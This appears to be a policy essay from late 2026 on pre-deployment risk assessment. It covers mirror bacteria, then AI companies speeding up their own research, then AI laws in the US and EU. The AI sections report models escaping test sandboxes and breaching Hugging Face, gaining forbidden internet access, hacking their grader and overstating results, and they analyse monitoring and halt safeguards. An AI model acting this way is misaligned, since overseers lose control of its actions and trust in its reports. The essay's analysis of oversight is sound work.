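Zhu thinks the warning is very premature. Zhu's laboratory needed nearly four years to make a single large fragment of a mirror protein, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from separate parts. Zhu argues that if scientists accept a moratorium because of something this remote, they would have to accept similar rules across chemistry, physics and computer science. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, agrees that the risks deserve thought but says "we should not restrict research too early", as quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

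Some of the biology is also uncertain. Bacteria carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore recognise a whole mirror bacterium better than experiments with mirror proteins suggest. The National Academies also mention at least one study in which some antibodies preferred right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror bacteria. Speakers at the workshop disagreed about how well such organisms would survive in the wild, and one said that important evidence for judging the threat was missing.

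Researchers could settle some of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror glycans and proteins, which doesn't require making anything that reproduces. Adamala and colleagues support such work. It is much harder to find out whether a mirror bacterium could compete in soil or seawater without making one. Estimates of the risk should therefore be tentative, but the uncertainty is a poor reason to create such a bacterium.

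Zhu's comparison with other fields is less convincing, because most research offers benefits that people can't get another way, and few experiments could produce something that reproduces and can't be recalled. At the workshop, Michael Imperiale, who had served on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers, proposed judging risky experiments by their benefits, safety and alternatives. Gerald Epstein of the research organisation RAND replied that this wasn't enough if an experiment could credibly end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was clearly of that kind.

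Another worry is that a long public report on the feasibility of mirror bacteria might give somebody the idea of making them. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, accept that someone might try in the mistaken belief that mirror bacteria would make a controllable weapon. But they think secrecy is unworkable, because the materials and skills exist around the world, and that it would make rival countries suspicious of one another. The 2024 report covered both the danger and the methods, and publishing the methods is harder to defend.

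### Agreement without a law

In February 2025 scientists met to discuss mirror life at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA 50 years earlier. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who had helped write the 2024 warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026 Ireland also found no group known to be working on mirror bacteria.

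Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. In July 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in a draft report, although Charo pointed out that nobody could enforce it. Germany's biological safety committee recognised the potential risks and supported more discussion. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for a global forum to define red lines.

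The meetings behind this agreement were not fully independent of one another. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that Smith directs, supported several of them and requested the National Academies workshop. Eleven of the people who wrote the warning sit on the fund's advisory committee. The workshop's proceedings record what individuals said and are not a consensus finding. Zhu, the best-known critic, also has an interest, because restrictions could affect Zhu's research.

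None of this produced a binding rule. The nearest thing in the United States is the 2026 ban on federal funding for dangerous biological research. The ban might cover a mirror bacterium, but the seven banned results listed in Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) are mostly changes to organisms that already exist. In August 2026, RAND researchers wrote that the field's most pressing deficit was the lack of any concerted effort to govern it, according to an abstract in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations.

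### Why the assessment could come first

The scientists had little to lose by giving up mirror bacteria, because only a few laboratories aimed to make them, nobody was selling a product, and no large investor was waiting for a return. Smith told 80,000 Hours that making mirror life would cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, so no one was likely to do it casually. This was the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when control is easiest.

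Commercial interests do affect related research on mirror molecules. Drug companies are among the dozens of groups that make these molecules, and people disagree most about the mirror ribosome, which could help produce them. Scientists quickly agreed not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody needed, but a similar agreement about the ribosome would be much harder to reach because there is a market for it.

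### How long the lead will last

The 2024 warning estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range. If the expected arrival dates had not changed, the range would now be 8 to 28 years, so mirror bacteria may be slightly further off than they seemed in 2024. More likely, the estimate is too rough to show a change of a few years.

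Risk assessment's lead over the technology may well shrink. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board expects continued progress to lower the cost and complexity of making mirror life, which would let more people attempt it. ZME Science says artificial intelligence is speeding up synthetic biology. Much of the progress will come from researchers with no interest in mirror life, such as those trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and a ban on mirror bacteria wouldn't slow them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters how close the capability is and how regulation would change that.

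When to regulate depends partly on how much time remains before mirror bacteria can be made. Zhu would wait to regulate until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so Zhu thinks governments would still have time to act and would know more by then. In their strategy for the United States, Kalra and colleagues reject waiting because there are few reliable warning signs and prevention may be impossible once a mirror organism exists.

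Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mirror bacterium would be created eight years after the first ordinary synthetic cell, and that countries need six years to negotiate and pass laws. Zhu's plan would then work with two years to spare. If better tools cut the eight years to four, but countries still needed six to pass laws, the laws would come two years too late.

Governments could keep the useful part of Zhu's proposal by negotiating now and letting the strictest controls take effect when someone reaches the checkpoint. Until then, researchers could go on making drugs and testing the glycan objection. Laboratories would still have to report their progress so that someone notices the first synthetic cell. Governments could ban making the mirror bacterium itself without waiting for any checkpoint, since almost nobody is asking to make one.

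## AI companies: assessing systems that speed up their own development

Scientists found it easy to agree not to make mirror bacteria, partly because nobody was selling them. AI companies, by contrast, earn billions of dollars from their models and use them to build better ones. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little human input. In the second half of 2026, two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published evidence that their progress was speeding up, and leaders at both proposed limits on the pace.

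### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

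Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, a project takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the time it used to, so the researchers work about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Nuclear regulators had the same problem in the 1960s, when applications multiplied without a matching increase in reviewers.

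Anthropic also tracks how often its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, succeed without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, their success rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

A higher success rate can matter more than it seems. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes along the way, agents that succeed at 26% of tasks would finish about one project in 840. At 76%, they would finish about one in four. Most projects would still fail, so people remain essential to long projects.

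AI agents do best when someone has set the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer model made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

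*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for any company that hopes to have AI check its own research.

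This comparison covered only one technique, and agents might come closer to matching others. The evidence so far suggests that AI is very good at improving a given metric and much worse at finding new ideas. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from incremental work. If so, companies could speed up development a great deal before their models produce any original ideas.

### Has the pace doubled?

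In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Comparing the first two over time would give a rough idea of whether control is keeping up with capability. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures, but companies that report on themselves can choose what to count, so outside measurement is more convincing.

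METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, attempted such an assessment between 12 August and 29 October. It placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

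METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

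The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

In a comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same boost as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument, since it found strong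 evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

OpenAI's data are harder to explain in this way. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't have lowered the loss directly.

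The factor of seven doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly by other means. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a result of how the loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

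There is good evidence of some acceleration, but its size and cause are uncertain, and the cause affects how fast later progress will be. If a company's pace doubles once, the next three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If better AI keeps speeding up research, so that the pace doubles every year, they bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The third yearly safety review would then have to cover eight years' worth of change.

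### Harm before release

OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, to assess whether a model was too dangerous to release. In 2026, the trouble arose before the release decision.

OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and compromised some of the company's research systems. They also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs.

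The model did the damage at Hugging Face before it was released, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Training and testing a technology also involve using it, as the low-power test at Chernobyl did. The tests also had to be risky to be informative. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities, because testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything.

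OpenAI also underestimated what the model that escaped could do, so its monitoring system was not running on that model, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is a general weakness of safeguards that depend on a capability estimate, because if the estimate is too low, the safeguard is missing when people need it.

Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was a deviation, well short of a bounded loss of control. But Amodei thinks that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. The incident shows that intending to contain a model isn't enough, and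 that its developers may not know how capable it is when they start testing.

### Two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI had separately paused work on its Astra model, which it thought might have reached the Preparedness Framework's critical threshold for hacking ability.

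The company made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system samples everything a model writes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, so a run that would have taken 10 weeks takes about 12 on the same machines. This burden is modest compared with the harm a serious escape would cause.

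After the September incident, OpenAI paused for a second time, and it did not train or evaluate its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. It had also resumed work on Astra by November, when it published data on a version called GPT-6.2 Astra. The second incident came only a month after the first reforms, which suggests that those reforms were incomplete. But OpenAI noticed the problem and stopped, which many of the organisations in earlier cases failed to do.

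OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must now pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and if monitors detect that a model has gone online anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

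The 35 seconds are counted only from the order to halt. If an alert takes 30 minutes, the model has more than 50 times that long to act before anyone knows there is a problem. Faster detection would therefore help far more than a faster switch. Automatic stopping removes the time a person needs to decide, but only for events that the monitors detect.

### A safety case for training

During the second pause, OpenAI published a proposal for assessing models earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

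In a safety case for a training run, a company could argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried. The first argument is simpler, but it stops holding as the model improves, which is the purpose of the run. The documentation would therefore need to state how far training may go before somebody checks the argument again.

An argument from safeguards lasts longer but is harder to prove. If containment fails in one run in 100, monitoring misses one escape in ten, and the halt comes too late one time in ten, then one run in 10,000 leads to harm, assuming these failures are independent. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the model works out how to defeat all three safeguards, the risk is about 11 times as high. Nuclear engineers also face events that can disable several safeguards at once, such as floods, but a model could disable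 them deliberately.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines rightly place the assessment before the dangerous work, but they leave the company to accept its own documentation, and the assessment can't prevent that work unless someone is able to refuse approval.

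### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a section on the dangers of letting AI automate AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

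Anthropic's public report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The 0.03 gap between that figure and two is meaningless when the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so a threshold of two can't work as a precise line. Acting when the range includes the threshold would be safer than waiting for the central estimate to cross it.

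The public can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But redacting for this reason also lets a company withhold evidence that it is moving too fast.

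METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than the Manhattan Project's secrecy, which ruled out any outside review. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR was very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

Timing was another problem, because METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks of development brings as much progress as 32 weeks did before. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's charts show new internal models in August and September. A reassuring verdict on the July models was weak evidence about these newer ones.

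### Amodei's plan and embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on safety could keep up. He did not propose halting training. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of that time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so there is more to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

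This meets one of the conditions for a useful delay, that somebody has work to do during it. Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly researchers find better methods, which nobody has reliably estimated.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for others, and says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some such agreements are legally difficult. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

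Evaluators embedded in a laboratory might notice a project that nobody had reported, whereas the committee that reviewed enhanced pathogens saw only the projects that officials sent to it. Embedded evaluators could also work during training, which would shorten the 16-week lag.

Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator who is there by invitation has no such power. Karpf also expects pay to undermine evaluators' independence, because those who earn a fifth as much as company staff with the same skills will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

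METR's work in 2026 supports some of this criticism. Its team was tiny, it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic controlled what it could publish. But METR wrote publicly that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, and it disclosed how much evidence the company had redacted. A captured reviewer would probably not have done that. The larger gap is that METR could only report its findings and had no authority to stop a training run.

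### Limits based on loss

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure of progress that rival companies could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so companies should track how well their models predict.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is

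L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.70 to about 2.

Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, each of which companies would commit not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning that a model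 writes before it answers.

A limit of this kind could let developers stop and assess a model before it learns to act on its own, because they know the loss before reinforcement learning begins. The limit also applies regardless of how much of the research AI has done. But developers would have little time to decide. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell during most of 2026, a model family would pass through the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

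Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious is that loss doesn't register what a model learns afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures Kaplan gave, in which the index is Anthropic's measure of general capability:

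| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have applied equally to the three Claude models, although the index rose by ten points across them. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

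Companies could also change the number without changing the model much, by altering the training mix or the format of the test. Even an honest comparison is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments aren't hard. Kaplan notes that each company measured its loss on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes.

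Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting a high score, which the model may learn to do by cheating. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system that was grading them.

Kaplan would combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Using several measures makes cheating harder but creates more room to argue about whether anyone has crossed a line. That problem is likely to grow, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming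 harder to measure.

Another problem with limiting finished models, Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, is that a company could obey the limit while it continued to discover better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit was lifted. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power. These would have to cover all of a company's research, because single training runs can be surprisingly small. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If that is right, Pachocki's milestones might be formally met without such evidence.

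### Who should set the pace?

Karpf mainly objects that the companies are designing their own regulation. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and Karpf thinks each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but sincerity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission's history shows the risk of letting the same body promote a technology and decide how much checking it needs.

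OpenAI proposed a limit based on loss, which would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are if nobody corrected for tokens. Anthropic relies heavily on an index that it calculates itself. Both companies have given good technical reasons for their choices, but an outside body that doesn't sell models should choose the measure and do the measuring.

For now, the companies have most of the relevant knowledge, and they have voluntarily published information that no government had obtained. That is a good reason to start from their proposals, but not to let them decide when a limit is low enough or whether anyone has met it. Amodei himself wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and has since proposed principles for legislation.

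Rivals may also refuse to follow. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but none of the leading companies had slowed down for long. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and in the same weeks METR was finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. Anthropic's November internal model scored far above its best released model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while urging the industry to be careful, and argues that it could set a good example from second place.

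Competition from other countries makes the problem harder, and how much harder depends on the size of the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading companies are nine months ahead of a rival that won't slow down. Stopping for a year would put them three months behind, while working at half speed for a year would leave them three months ahead. Amodei argues similarly in a second essay that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Slowing down could shrink the lead by less than in this example, because a rival that learns by copying the leaders would have less to copy. It could shrink the lead by much more if the rival stole the leaders' unreleased models.

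## Laws and bills that would require AI to be assessed before use

OpenAI and Anthropic can drop their voluntary limits at any time, which makes legal requirements important. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws requiring developers to assess their most capable models. Neither law requires official approval before a developer uses or releases such a model. Some American proposals would go further, and a major difference between them is whether the assessment must happen before a company's own staff start using the model.

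### Written plans in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds but must follow them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

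When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state the extent to which it used outside evaluators. The rules for internal use are lighter. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law does not give any official the power to block a model's release.

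New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law, which it closely follows. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature dropped that rule when they amended the law.

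California's threshold of 10^26 operations already looks out of date, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still has to publish a framework, but its models below the threshold are not "frontier models" under the law, however capable they are. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

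### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a long guide to SB 53, published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It starts from the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating before the risks are clear and regulating too late. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can write better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

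This is a sensible way to begin when officials know less than the people they regulate. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator adjusts a cap as it learns, but California has no cap. If the summaries showed that a model was dangerous, the state would need a new law, or another existing one, to act.

SB 53 also relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Officials receive summaries but have no right under the law to test a model. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. Even after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR was unsure how to interpret the evidence, and officials who read quarterly summaries will learn less.

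Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to build up its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Their own list of contributors shows how scarce independent experts are. Since finishing the work, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

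### Europe's rules and the power behind them

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

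Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. As of December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, so there is little record to judge them by.

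A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that signs must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, evaluate its models at set points during development, and normally bring in outside evaluators. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, with a short extension in some cases.

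The Act and the Code are weakest on models that companies use only internally. The Act mostly applies to models on the European market, and it exempts research and testing done before they reach that market. The Code provides for assessment throughout a model's life, but it applies only to companies that have signed it. A company that never sold its best model, and used it only to build better ones, might not be covered by the Act at all.

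### Voluntary reviews in Washington

The US government has relied on persuasion. By late July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary system for evaluating advanced models before public release, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). It was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models would count as frontier, and whether companies could refuse in practice. If companies feel unable to refuse, the reviews may restrain them more than truly optional ones would. But unless the government publishes its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed on its merits.

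Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei says it also encourages something like embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary seems fair, since a company that breaks a voluntary agreement risks little more than embarrassment.

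### Bills in Congress

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which sponsors from both parties introduced on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone piece of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The independent audits would be the main advance on California, where a company only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

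The bill would also set uniform national standards, which could override state laws. An earlier draft would have overridden some of them for three years, and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a weak federal law replaced a stronger state law, companies could have fewer duties than before.

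Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one congressman pressed for the bill to include language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This would be a substantial change, because audits and model cards would do little to stop a model that escapes during testing.

Senate proposals would give the government a larger role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor AI systems, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking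 part. Senator Maria Cantwell also favours federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders want AI legislation, will take control of both chambers in January. They will still need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills, and the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

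### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's principles

Anthropic has made several proposals, which differ on how much power the government should have. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regular public risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. It also proposed that federal law override state law only on the safety functions that the federal law covered.

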